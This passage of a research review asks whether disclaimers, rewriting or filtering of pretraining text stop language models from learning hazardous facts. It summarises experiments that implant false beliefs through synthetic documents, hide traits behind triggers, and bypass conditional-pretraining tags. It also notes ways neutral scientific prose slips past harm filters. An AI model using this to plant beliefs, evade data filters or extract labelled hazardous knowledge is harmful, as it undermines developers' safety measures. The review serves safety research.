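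For the strongest models, the assumption that uplift comes from recorded facts is weaker in cybersecurity than in either of the other domains. These models are dangerous largely because they are good programmers, and defenders need the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Rewriting or deleting accounts of particular attacks would not remove those abilities. A direct test would compare how two equally capable models perform on the same network, with one trained without any writing about security. The December tests compared successive models instead, so they cannot show how much removing that writing would have mattered.

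## Whether disclaimers and warnings stop models from learning facts

Rewriting can reduce the uplift from written facts only if the new framing stops a model from learning the facts or recalling them later. The loss formula allows this, because training on a rewrite teaches a model to predict each fact after a warning, and the model might fail to produce the fact without one. Several teams have attached labels to training text to see what models learn from it, and their results depend heavily on what the label implies about the text.

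### False, fictional or dangerous

Suppose one sentence is added to the top of the bread recipe in a corpus. If it says "This recipe is false," a reader who trusts it should look for other quantities. "This recipe comes from a novel" leaves open whether the quantities are right, since the novelist may have invented them or copied them from a cookbook. "This recipe is dangerous" implies that the recipe works, because a recipe that did nothing would do no harm. A warning that a laboratory procedure could kill thousands of people likewise implies that the procedure works.

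People who rewrite technical text will mostly add warnings that it is dangerous. Maini and colleagues also wanted context explaining why some statements are misleading, which suits a page of racial myths. But a developer cannot honestly call an accurate protocol false, and a model that believed the label would learn incorrect science. Experiments that label claims as false therefore test a stronger label than a rewriter could normally use. If models learn claims even when the text calls them false, a danger warning is unlikely to prevent that learning.

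### Documents with a disclaimer on top

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, generally one claim at a time. Some claims were egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The rest were false accounts of recent events, dated either before or after the end of the model's training data. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens that treated the claim as true, including news articles and textbook passages. The team fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

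In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, then checked which temperature its answers fitted. They also warned the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and had a second model argue with it for four turns. The model mostly kept believing the plausible claims throughout these tests, but its belief in the egregious ones was fragile.

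The team then repeated the training with various kinds of text added to the documents, or to training conversations about the same claims.

| Added to the training text | Effect on plausible claims | Effect on egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the document is synthetic and meant to implant a falsehood | little or none | weaker belief |
| The same notice, plus an account of what is false | little or none | weaker belief |
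| Instruction to pretend, at the top of a document | weaker belief when the model saw the true and false accounts side by side | no belief |
| Instruction to pretend, at the start of a conversation | no belief | no belief |

A more conspicuous notice, which attributed the document to "Makebelievistan", did no better at keeping the model from learning the plausible claims. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model cited the disclaimer and answered that they were false. Slocum and colleagues conclude that during training the model either did not use its ability to recognize the documents as false or absorbed their content anyway.

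Hazardous facts are much more like the plausible claims, where the disclaimers failed, than the egregious ones, because they are true and so agree with the rest of the science in the corpus. Among the 24 claims, the probability the model gave to the false answer before training was a good predictor of how firmly it believed the claim afterwards.

The instruction to pretend worked much better. Each conversation opened with instructions that set out the false account, called it false and told the model to act as if it were true. Once the researchers removed these instructions, the model no longer showed any belief in the claims. They think the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary, truthful behaviour. It may also have helped that the instructions contained the claims, so the model could copy them and rely less on storing them. Copying can't be the whole explanation,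 because the longer disclaimer also summarised the claims, yet the model still believed the plausible ones. Under either explanation, the result gives little reason to expect a safety warning to stop a model from learning facts, because a warning doesn't ask the model to play a role and seldom states the technical details in advance.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar effect for behaviour, in which a prompt that elicits an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can suppress the trait when the prompt is absent. The paper suggests that the model may learn to show the trait only when a trigger is present, and notes that traits occasionally appear without it. If a model learned a fact this way, the fact would still be in the parameters, and someone with the weights could try to recover it by looking for the trigger or training the model further.

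In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a model that believes a claim only when the prompt states it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many false claims, stating each claim in a tagged part of the prompt before its document. On simple questions, the original model treated an unfamiliar claim in the tag as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

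The more relevant result came when they compared three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the parameters, to choose one. With the tag in the prompt, all three led to the same level of belief within 64 steps. Without the tag, the model remained as sceptical as before at the lowest rate, but believed the claims at two and four times that rate. So a label can confine belief in a claim to prompts that contain the label, but in this experiment that depended on a routine training setting. The conditions also favoured confinement, because the tag stated the claim and a safety warning normally would not.

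### Reliable and unreliable sources

A model might also learn during training which labels are reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source and "xyz" is the alias. The training data also contained questions and answers that used the aliases. These answers always agreed with definitions that had one tag and never with definitions that had another.

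In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases. The model then answered questions about a new alias better if its definition had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned. The effect was small, but it grew with model size and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters.

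This is some of the best evidence that a label can weaken learning, but the tag worked because it predicted false content. Danger warnings on accurate text would predict accurate content, so a model that learned what each label predicts would have no reason to discount the text. The losses on the training definitions were also almost identical for both tags, so the model had learned to predict the definitions tagged as unreliable about as well as the others, although it relied on them less when answering questions.

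The team also replaced the tags with plain English definitions saying that an alias "is" or "is not" a certain person. Models were better at naming the person after "is", but "is" gave no advantage over "is not" on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country they lived in. The literal denial therefore affected only some of what models learned from the sentence.

Slocum and colleagues found little evidence that their model weighed the credibility of its sources. The model's belief was just as strong when the documents cited invented people and institutions, or none, as when they cited famous ones. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

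*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when a prompt contains conflicting claims, models clearly prefer those from more credible sources. The disclaimer experiments suggest that models are less careful about sources in their training data, so a developer who sees a model handle sources sensibly in conversation might wrongly expect the same in training.

Labels can also change how much a model stores. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes models pretrained on one-eighth useful synthetic facts and seven-eighths junk. Random facts in the junk sharply reduced how many useful facts the models retained. Adding a special symbol to the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, recovered part of this loss. With the symbol, models that saw each useful fact 300 times stored about as much as models that saw it 100 times with no junk. The symbol helped because it identified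 text worth learning. A tag placed consistently on hazardous pages would also identify text full of precise facts, so this result gives no reason to expect a model to store less of that text.

### Conditional pretraining and harmfulness tags

Some developers use labels to control what a model writes, and accept that it will learn the labelled text. In conditional pretraining, an automatic scorer rates each piece of text, and the developer puts a "good" token in front of pieces that score well and a "bad" token in front of the rest. For a piece of text x with label c, training maximises

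log P(c, x) = log P(c) + log P(x | c)

The last term rewards the model for accurately predicting harmful text after a "bad" token. At deployment, the developer begins the model's context with the "good" token, so the model samples from P(x | good), where harmful text is rare.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used conditional pretraining to train models of 124 million parameters from scratch. The average toxicity of their output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. On two of the three tasks, filtering out the undesirable text significantly reduced general ability, and conditional pretraining avoided most of that loss. The researchers wanted the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it. That is a sensible aim for insults, since a model that can recognize insults can help moderate them. But if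 the text describes a weapons procedure, the model still learns the procedure, even though it usually does not output it.

Marking bad text with a "bad" token during training does not always stop a model from producing such text. When another model searched for prompts that would produce bad output, the outputs kept getting worse over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off. A person who controls the whole prompt, as any user of an open-weight model does, could also start with the "bad" token and ask for the text the developer wanted to avoid.

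One of the three tasks was avoiding personal information such as email addresses and telephone numbers. These are the closest match to hazardous details because they are arbitrary facts. Conditional pretraining made the model output fewer of them. The measure counted details in the output, so it could not show whether the model had failed to store them or had stored them and output them less often.

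Chen and colleagues, who tested filtering at Anthropic, contrast it with conditional training, which they argue "still trains models to acquire harmful knowledge" that jailbreaks may bring out. They did not test this claim, but the formula supports it, since the model is still rewarded for predicting a hazardous detail when the text is labeled.

Maini and colleagues compared introducing a harmfulness tag during pretraining with introducing it only in post-training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the first model complied with about 8% of harmful requests and the second with about 30%. Early tagging therefore made the model less inclined to comply, but someone running an open-weight model can leave out the search procedure that steers it away from the tag.

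Slocum and colleagues found an example of a tag affecting models' behaviour but not their knowledge. At first, their models kept bringing up the implanted claims in unrelated conversations. The team then began every training document with a fixed tag, which the models were not trained to predict, and mixed in ordinary web pages. After this, the models mentioned the claims much less often but still believed them.

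### Believing a claim and being able to repeat it

Most of these experiments measure belief, but a person who wants a dangerous procedure only needs the model to repeat it. A model can correctly label a novel as fiction and still recount the plot. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, asked their models whether various things were real or fictional. The original model could tell real places and organisations from famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, partly because it had learned a lot about Hogwarts.

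A label reading "false" or "fiction" could therefore stop the model from ever treating the text as true and still leave the text available to anyone who asks for the story or the discredited recipe. The same could be true of the successful experiment with pretending. Slocum and colleagues showed that the model did not believe the claims in its ordinary role, but they did not test whether a user could recover the false account by asking the model to pretend again.

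Models also seem to repeat a claim more easily than they use it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the corresponding false choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. Slocum and colleagues' models did use their false beliefs in other tasks, perhaps because they were trained on more varied documents.

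This gap affects who benefits from a model. A trained chemist can apply a procedure that the model can only recite, while a novice may need the model to adapt it to poor equipment or work out why it failed. If a label left a model able to recite a fact but not to reason with it, the label would give some protection against novices and very little against experts. But Tian and Rizoiu used no warnings, so the gap they found is not evidence that warnings would widen it.

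Researchers also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models forgot the inflated number of arrests but still asserted that people had been arrested for arson. A model can thus forget an exact figure but retain the general claim, which would help a developer if the figure were the hazardous part. The developer would still need to know which figures the model had forgotten and whether further training could restore them.

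### What a pretraining test would need

Supporters of rewriting can fairly object that most of these studies fine-tuned finished models on invented facts, whereas pretraining starts with an untrained model, covers an enormous range of subjects and repeats most facts far less often. Korbak and colleagues and the study that mixed facts with junk both trained models from scratch, but neither tested whether a safety warning keeps a model from learning a true procedure.

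The difference in repetition is the best reason for caution. Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about a single claim before the model believed it. A disclaimer that fails when a claim is repeated that often might work better on a detail that appears five times in the whole corpus. But a rare detail is also harder to learn without a warning, so low recall alone would not show that the warning had worked.

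Other differences could make warnings either more or less effective. A model early in pretraining cannot yet interpret a warning, which should weaken the warning's effect. A large model near the end of pretraining can interpret it well, and the experiments on source tags suggest that larger models respond more strongly to such signals. But hazardous facts are true, so every accurate document on a related subject supports them, whereas invented facts often conflict with what the model has already learned. The objection leaves the size of any effect uncertain without giving a reason to expect danger warnings to prevent much learning.

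A proper test could build on the design Chen and colleagues used for filtering. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of examples, one model on all the data and the other on filtered data. A test of labels would add models trained on the same documents with a danger warning, a denial or a fiction label at the top. It would also need a model trained on the documents with a neutral passage of the same length, to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of added text. The documents could describe an invented craft with exact quantities and an unusual order of steps, so the test wouldn't require hazardous material. Some details would appear once in the corpus and others a thousand times.

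The researchers would then ask for the details without the label, in several formats, and also ask what the discredited or fictional version said. After that they would fine-tune each model briefly on related text to see whether missing details came back faster than in the model that never saw them. If A is the share of details a model gets right, the protection from a label is

label effect = (A_plain − A_label) / (A_plain − A_deleted)

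A value of zero means that the label made no difference, and a value of one means that it worked as well as deletion.

That fraction is informative only if its denominator, the effect of deletion, is large. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on WMDP was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, each with a margin of 0.4 points. A warning with a quarter of the effect of deletion would have lowered the score by about 0.7 points, which is difficult to tell from noise. Testing with invented details would make the gap much wider, because a model that had never seen them could only guess.

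## Whether paraphrasing loses technical detail or makes it easier to learn

A language model that rewrites a dangerous passage to add a warning also changes the wording, and often the genre and the intended reader. This could reduce the danger if details drop out. It could also increase the danger, because developers rewrite training text when they want a model to learn facts thoroughly.

### Knowing a biography by heart

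The best-known evidence comes from an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, the 2023 paper *Knowledge Storage and Extraction*. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography, a design that Zucchet and colleagues later adapted. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half.

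With one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Rewording the biographies and reordering their sentences made its accuracy much higher.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One version | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of sentences | 41% |
| One wording, five orders of sentences | 70% |
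| Five wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state partway through a biography. When the model had trained on only one version of each biography, the classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned that a certain birth date followed by a certain university leads to a certain company, and a question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply the start of that chain. After the model trained on five reworded and shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier could identify nearly every fact as soon as the model had read the name. Only the link between the person and the facts stayed the same across the five versions, so the model learned that link.

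A model might therefore memorise a single copy of a dangerous protocol and still be unable to answer questions about it, and training on several rewritten versions could fix this. But the problem is probably small in practice. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers into pretraining, a model that saw one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people it had not been asked about in training. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about others who had only one. Web text contains many questions and restatements, so a commercial model should be able to use many facts it has read in only one form.

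### Paraphrases and new genres

An experiment in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) seemed to contradict the first one. The researchers resumed the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model and inserted passages about fictional subjects. They inserted each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, either as identical copies or as paraphrases. Identical copies raised the probability of the right answers more at first, even on reworded test sentences. But those gains faded faster, and by the end of the experiment the two methods had produced similar gains.

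Chang and colleagues found that the retained share of a gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps since the last exposure. They infer a "learnability threshold", a gap between exposures beyond which the model loses each gain before the next one arrives and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. A pipeline that turns one document into several shortens those gaps, which could allow the model to learn a rare fact it would otherwise miss.

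A September paper, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026), offers batch size as an explanation for the disagreement about paraphrases. A batch is the set of text sequences a model processes before each update to its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, while Chang's team used 2,048. Lee, Huang and colleagues varied the batch size and found that paraphrases mainly stop a model from overfitting to repeated text. Large batches do the same by mixing in more unrelated text, which makes paraphrases redundant. Commercial developers pretrain with very large batches, so plain paraphrasing may do little for them.

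Changing the genre had a more lasting effect. Lee and colleagues collected 36 recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and used a language model to rewrite them as blog posts, textbook chapters and online questions and answers. In the test closest to real pretraining, they resumed training a 7-billion-parameter model with its original data and settings, and inserted text about the documents at each of 100 steps. The amount of inserted text was the same in every version of the training. The first column of results shows the average log-probability of the exact phrase missing from a sentence, where a number closer to zero is better. The other two show accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

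| Inserted text | Exact phrase | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.3 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | −10.0 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.3 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and new genres | −9.6 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New genres only | −12.0 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The bottom row is closest to the case where a developer replaces each harmful document with rewrites. The model in that row gave the exact phrase a probability roughly seven times lower than a model trained on the originals did, which gives some support to the idea that rewriting blurs detail. But it did better on questions about stated facts, and much better on questions that required combining facts, even though only 33% of the tested phrases appeared word for word in the new-genre texts, compared with 70% in the originals.

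Adding the new genres improved recall of stated facts only modestly, and it worsened recall for the medical case reports, which are probably closer to a laboratory protocol than court opinions are. For the computer science papers, the team excluded questions whose answers contained mathematical notation, so the results provide little evidence about formulas. The benefit of new genres was almost absent in a model with one billion parameters and grew with size up to 32 billion, the largest the team tested.

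The safety rewrites by Maini and colleagues also change the genre, so they are more like these texts than like paraphrases. But Lee's team wrote for university students, doctors in training and technical readers, not for children.

### Rewriting as a teaching method

Other teams have used rewriting to teach models as many facts as possible. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline, drawing analogies or quizzing itself, and then use them to write new training text. They compared this with simpler methods on 3,449 obscure questions that Wikipedia articles can answer. The model had 8 billion parameters, and each method that generated text produced about 4 billion words.

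| Training on the relevant articles | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Repeating the articles | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

Active Reading did about as well as giving the untrained model the right article in its prompt, which scored 65.9%. Once a method had written 75 pieces of text about a document, most of the answers appeared somewhere in that text, and generated questions and answers covered the most. Active Reading therefore did not win by including more facts, and the researchers think it won because its texts were more varied.

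Those scores come from intensive training on a small set of articles. When Lin and colleagues added other articles, recall of the original facts fell substantially, and they had to raise the learning rate and mix in more ordinary web text to restore it. Applying the method to all of Wikipedia raised a similar model's score on a related test, SimpleQA, from 7.3% to 23.5%, but this took a trillion tokens of generated text. They also mention an earlier method, EntiGraph (2024), which has a model write about the connections between the people and things in a document. It taught fewer facts than generated questions and answers, but models trained with it generalised better.

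*Kimi K2* (2025), which describes an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, reports a comparison closer to the choice at issue. Its developers continued training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested each on SimpleQA. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8%, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. Most of the improvement came with the first rewrite, so a developer can't assume that a model will learn less from a document just because it has been rewritten only once. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and its rewriting prompts demanded factual accuracy, which safety prompts may not.

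Varied training text seems to help a model use a fact more than it helps the model repeat it. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims using 40,000 synthetic documents and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Using more prompts hardly affected answers to direct questions, but greatly improved performance on tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* similarly reports that varied restatements helped a model apply a fact even when training included no examples of applying it. If this carries over to hazardous procedures, varied rewrites would mainly benefit novices, who need a model to do more than recite information.

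A small rewriting model can pass on the contents of a technical document even if it knows little about the subject, because it only needs to restate the text in front of it. Lee and colleagues generated their new-genre texts with eleven different models and settings. Models trained on these texts scored between 38.5% and 40.5% on stated facts, and all of them beat models trained on paraphrases. The generator that knew least about the subjects produced the best training text. Lin's team found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly more from text it had written itself than from text written by a 70-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues caution, however, that a weak model may fail in highly specialised fields, where it might not understand the source at all.

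### What rewriting loses

How much a rewriter keeps depends heavily on its instructions. *KItCAT* (2026) reproduces a prompt, from earlier work on teaching facts, with instructions to keep every specific detail and about the same length. Lee's prompt for paraphrasing medical reports lists what must stay, including doses, timelines and laboratory values. By contrast, one of the early prompts that Maini and colleagues abandoned was for a summary "avoiding explicit details". They ran those prompts on a model with 70 billion parameters, so the omissions weren't caused by using a small rewriter. They then asked GPT-4o how to reduce the omissions. They say their final prompt preserved more factual information, but don't give a figure.

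Most measurements of how much detail survives paraphrasing are indirect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two raters examined scientific text that language models had rewritten. Both independently noted lost details, changed notation and undefined abbreviations. Such faults would probably damage a protocol, but the raters' notes don't establish how common they are. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compared 1,000 web documents with their rewritten versions, using a score for overall similarity of meaning. Most largely kept their meaning, while a few changed significantly. The rewriter was free to fill gaps and expand on the original, so some of the changes were additions.

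Similarity scores are poor evidence of whether a rewrite kept the facts in the original. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers cut words from news articles and had a language model reconstruct the text. With two of the better methods of choosing which words to cut, people judged that 52% of the facts survived when half the words remained, 21% when three in ten remained and 3% when one in ten did. Another method destroyed essentially all the facts even with half the words left, yet the reconstructed articles, which were fluent but wrong, scored above 0.80 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning. The survival rates don't apply to rewriting, because restoring damaged text is much harder than rewriting intact text, but the problem with similarity scores matters when they are used to check rewrites. A high score doesn't show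 that the technical details survived, and even a low score doesn't establish that the dangerous ones were lost.

A rewriter can also get a detail wrong or refuse the task. If it changes an oven temperature from 230 °C to 320 °C, a model trained only on that version may learn the wrong number. Across a dozen versions, the right number would usually appear more often than any wrong one. A developer who discards refusals accidentally removes the passages that triggered them.

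### One recipe in twelve documents

A small calculation shows how loss and repetition interact. Suppose a marmalade recipe has 20 details worth keeping, such as weights, times, temperatures and tips for rescuing a batch that won't set. A developer has it rewritten as twelve documents, one for each of the prompt styles that Maini and colleagues mention. Each document keeps any given detail with probability q = 0.8, and what one document drops has no bearing on what the others drop. For n documents,

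expected appearances of a detail = nq = 12 × 0.8 = 9.6

chance that a detail vanishes altogether = (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.2¹² ≈ 0.000000004

The chance that a particular detail is missing from all twelve documents is about 1 in 244 million, and the chance that any of the 20 details is missing from all twelve is about 1 in 12 million. A particular detail has a 99.6% chance of appearing in at least half of the documents.

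Individual documents are much less complete. The chance that one of them has all 20 details is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, and the chance that at least one of the twelve does is only 13%. Someone who checked them one at a time would probably conclude that every rewrite had spoiled the recipe. But a model trains on all twelve, and if they all name the same marmalade, it has a good opportunity to associate the details with that name.

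The chance of losing a detail depends heavily on the number of versions:

| Share of details each document keeps | Lost with 1 document | Lost with 3 | Lost with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 28% |

These figures assume that omissions are independent, which is unrealistic, because the same rewriter following similar instructions for the same young readers will tend to drop the same details. In the extreme case, all twelve documents drop the same four of the 20 details, and those four are lost even though every document keeps 80%. In a more plausible case, three of the details are awkward for children, and each document keeps any one of them only 5% of the time but keeps each of the other 17 about 93% of the time. The average is still 80%, but each awkward detail has a 54% chance of vanishing from all twelve documents,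 while the others are practically certain to survive in at least one.

An average retention rate is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a developer would need to know whether the details that consistently disappear are the dangerous ones. There is no particular reason to expect that unless someone has told the rewriter what to look for.

### Which effect is larger

Whether paraphrasing loses technical detail or makes it easier to learn depends mostly on how many rewritten versions of the same information the model is trained on. Maini and colleagues rewrote each page in one randomly chosen style. If a rewrite keeps 80% of the details, each detail of a recipe found on a single page appears 0.8 times on average instead of once. Two rewrites would raise the average to 1.6. If each rewrite kept only a third of the details, it would take four to exceed the original exposure. Variety also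 helps a model use what it learns, so counting appearances may understate the effect of several versions.

A developer can produce several versions of the same text without intending to. People copy text from one web page to another, so a pipeline that picks a random style for each page could turn twelve copies of a recipe into a podcast, a lesson, a talk and several different conversations. Based on Allen-Zhu and Li's evidence, a model would learn better from these versions than from twelve identical copies. Removing duplicates before rewriting would prevent much of this, but would miss pages that describe the same procedure in different words.

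These experiments used biographies, encyclopedia articles, legal opinions and medical reports rather than hazardous text, so applying their results to weapons-relevant documents is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for isolated facts, because the mechanism doesn't depend on whether a fact is harmless. It is less safe for a long protocol, whose steps depend on one another and whose exact values matter. The lower probability of exact phrases in Lee's experiment and the poor result on medical facts suggest that rewriting might lose some of this detail. Defenders of rewriting would still have to show that an attacker needs the lost details and could not easily find them elsewhere.

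## Where weapons-relevant knowledge appears in training data

A developer can rewrite or delete only the documents that a filter flags, and many filters are designed to detect text that sounds harmful. A laboratory protocol that doesn't sound harmful may therefore enter the training data unchanged. Audits of large training corpora give some idea of how likely that is.

### Audits of harmful language

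Most audits search for abuse, pornography and falsehoods. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a searchable index of about 1.5 terabytes of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, so that an auditor could search all of it rather than a sample. They tested it with a dictionary of slurs and other abusive terms. They also searched English web text for obscene words and for misinformation phrases that ChatGPT suggested. Earlier work they cite found hate speech on 2% to 6% of the pages in Common Crawl and sexually explicit material on about 2%.

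A search for one false claim about vaccines returned both pages that promoted the claim and pages that refuted it. This is a problem when auditing for misinformation but not when looking for dangerous procedures, because a procedure is just as useful to a reader if the page's author disapproves of it. The same index could therefore help to find technical hazards if specialists supplied the search terms.

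*Towards Safer Pretraining* gives a more detailed breakdown, based on GPT-4o's labels for three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two filtered collections, FineWeb and C4. The paper calls pages that promote harm "toxic" and pages that discuss it "topical".

| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Toxic pages about illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
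| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% |

The scheme covers hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. It has no category for weapons science. A virology paper would probably count as safe, or as topical if it mentioned terrorism, and a developer who followed the scheme would keep it either way.

Maini and colleagues want anyone who releases a training corpus to publish a safety report with it. Their own report shows how a sample of the text scored on their scale from 0 to 5, with most of it at 0, and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear. The category for indiscriminate weapons lists 50 short phrases, mostly ones a journalist or thriller writer would use. A specialist writing up an experiment would have little reason to use them, so a corpus could contain few of these phrases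 and still be full of technical detail.

### Scoring a coffee recipe

The prompt that Maini and colleagues gave their graders is public, so readers can estimate how neutral scientific prose would score. The prompt defines each score by the text's language, themes, the advice it gives and the audience it suits. A text scores 0 if it is respectful and contains no adult themes, violence or references to illegal activity. Minor personal insults score 2, a brief mention of weaponry scores 3, and detailed references to illegal activities score 4.

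Suppose again that strong coffee were the hazard. The forum post that began "Sleep is for losers" would probably score 2 for the insult. A food scientist might describe the same drink like this:

> We steeped 100 g of coarse-ground coffee in 1 litre of water at 4 °C for 16 hours and filtered it through paper.

That sentence would score 0. The pipeline would rewrite the forum post and leave the paper alone, although both contain the whole recipe.

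A dangerous protocol might not get through so easily. The prompt requires a brief reason for each score and gives "WMD" as an example, so a grader that recognised the danger could award a 5. But it would have to infer what a lawful experiment, described in neutral language, might enable someone to do, and nothing else in the prompt directs it to technical content. The smaller classifier had even less guidance. To give it more harmful examples, the team added 9,000 texts from 4chan and two collections of toxic language, which would teach it a lot about abuse but very little about laboratory work.

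Maini and colleagues report no test on scientific papers, and their accuracy figures don't show how well their graders would do on them. The two graders together caught 95% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, and 75% of those it had scored 3 or higher. An off-the-shelf profanity checker caught 3% and 9%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's scores, so if GPT-4o-mini gave a dangerous protocol a 0, a grader that did the same would count as correct.

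The grader would flag some scientific text by accident. While choosing a grader, the team found that one candidate gave a 4 to a student's page about motorised sunglasses, apparently because of a joke about the sun's radiation. Another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets, citing "illegal activity". The team rejected both models, but the graders it chose also tended to score harmless text too high. A paper about a fatal disease might therefore score 1 or 2 and go to the rewriter, while a more dangerous paper with drier wording stayed unchanged.

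Most neutral scientific prose therefore probably passes through such a filter without being deleted or rewritten. This is an inference from the prompt, but it would be easy to check. Researchers can apply for access to the dual-use biology papers behind WMDP, and could use the classifier that Maini and colleagues released to count how many of them score a 0.

### Screening 410 million documents for biology

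O'Brien and colleagues built a filter based on subject matter and applied it to a pretraining corpus of 409,935,485 English web documents and an annealing mix of about 89 million documents. Half of the annealing mix's tokens came from more web text, 23% from academic papers, and the rest mainly from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange questions and answers, and instruction-response examples.

The first stage was a keyword screen. A language model extracted specialised terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP collection, then discarded those unrelated to biological risk, which left 6,178. The screen flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the annealing documents passed without being flagged.

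The strictest version of the filter removed every document the screen had flagged. In other versions, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed any with a passage whose probability of containing the targeted biology was above a set threshold. The team tried thresholds of about 1% and 50%.

| Filter | Removed from pretraining | Removed from annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword screen alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
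| Screen, then classifier set at about 1% | not reported | 4.96% |
| Screen, then classifier set at 50% | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The top row amounts to about 34.5 million web documents and 8.3 million annealing documents. With the classifier set at 50%, the figures fall to about 3.9 million and 1.8 million. At that setting, the classifier removed more than twice as large a share of the annealing mix as of the web corpus, which makes sense because the mix contains so many papers. A developer who filters only ordinary web text would miss much of the material.

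O'Brien and colleagues treated a scientific paper and its rewritten versions as equivalent when training their classifier to find dangerous knowledge. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were papers, and the team worried that a classifier trained on them would miss the same knowledge in a lecture or a news article. They therefore had a model rewrite each dual-use paper as an article, a lecture and an exam, and labelled every version as dual-use. For the lecture, they told the model to keep all the technical terminology and numerical data.

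### Oil prices and a basketball tournament

Most of the documents the filter removed from the annealing mix were academic papers or web pages. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a small random sample from each source and found that the academic papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. Some of the web pages were scientific too, but others only discussed the social and economic effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. The filter also removed Wikipedia articles on drugs and antimicrobial resistance, along with non-technical ones that mentioned a pandemic.

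The team prints a dozen of the removed documents that had gone through both the keyword screen and the classifier. They include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a summary of research on lung transplants, a news report on oil prices, an encyclopedia entry for a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to stop people from reverse-engineering software. The filter also removed some translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier was trained only on English.

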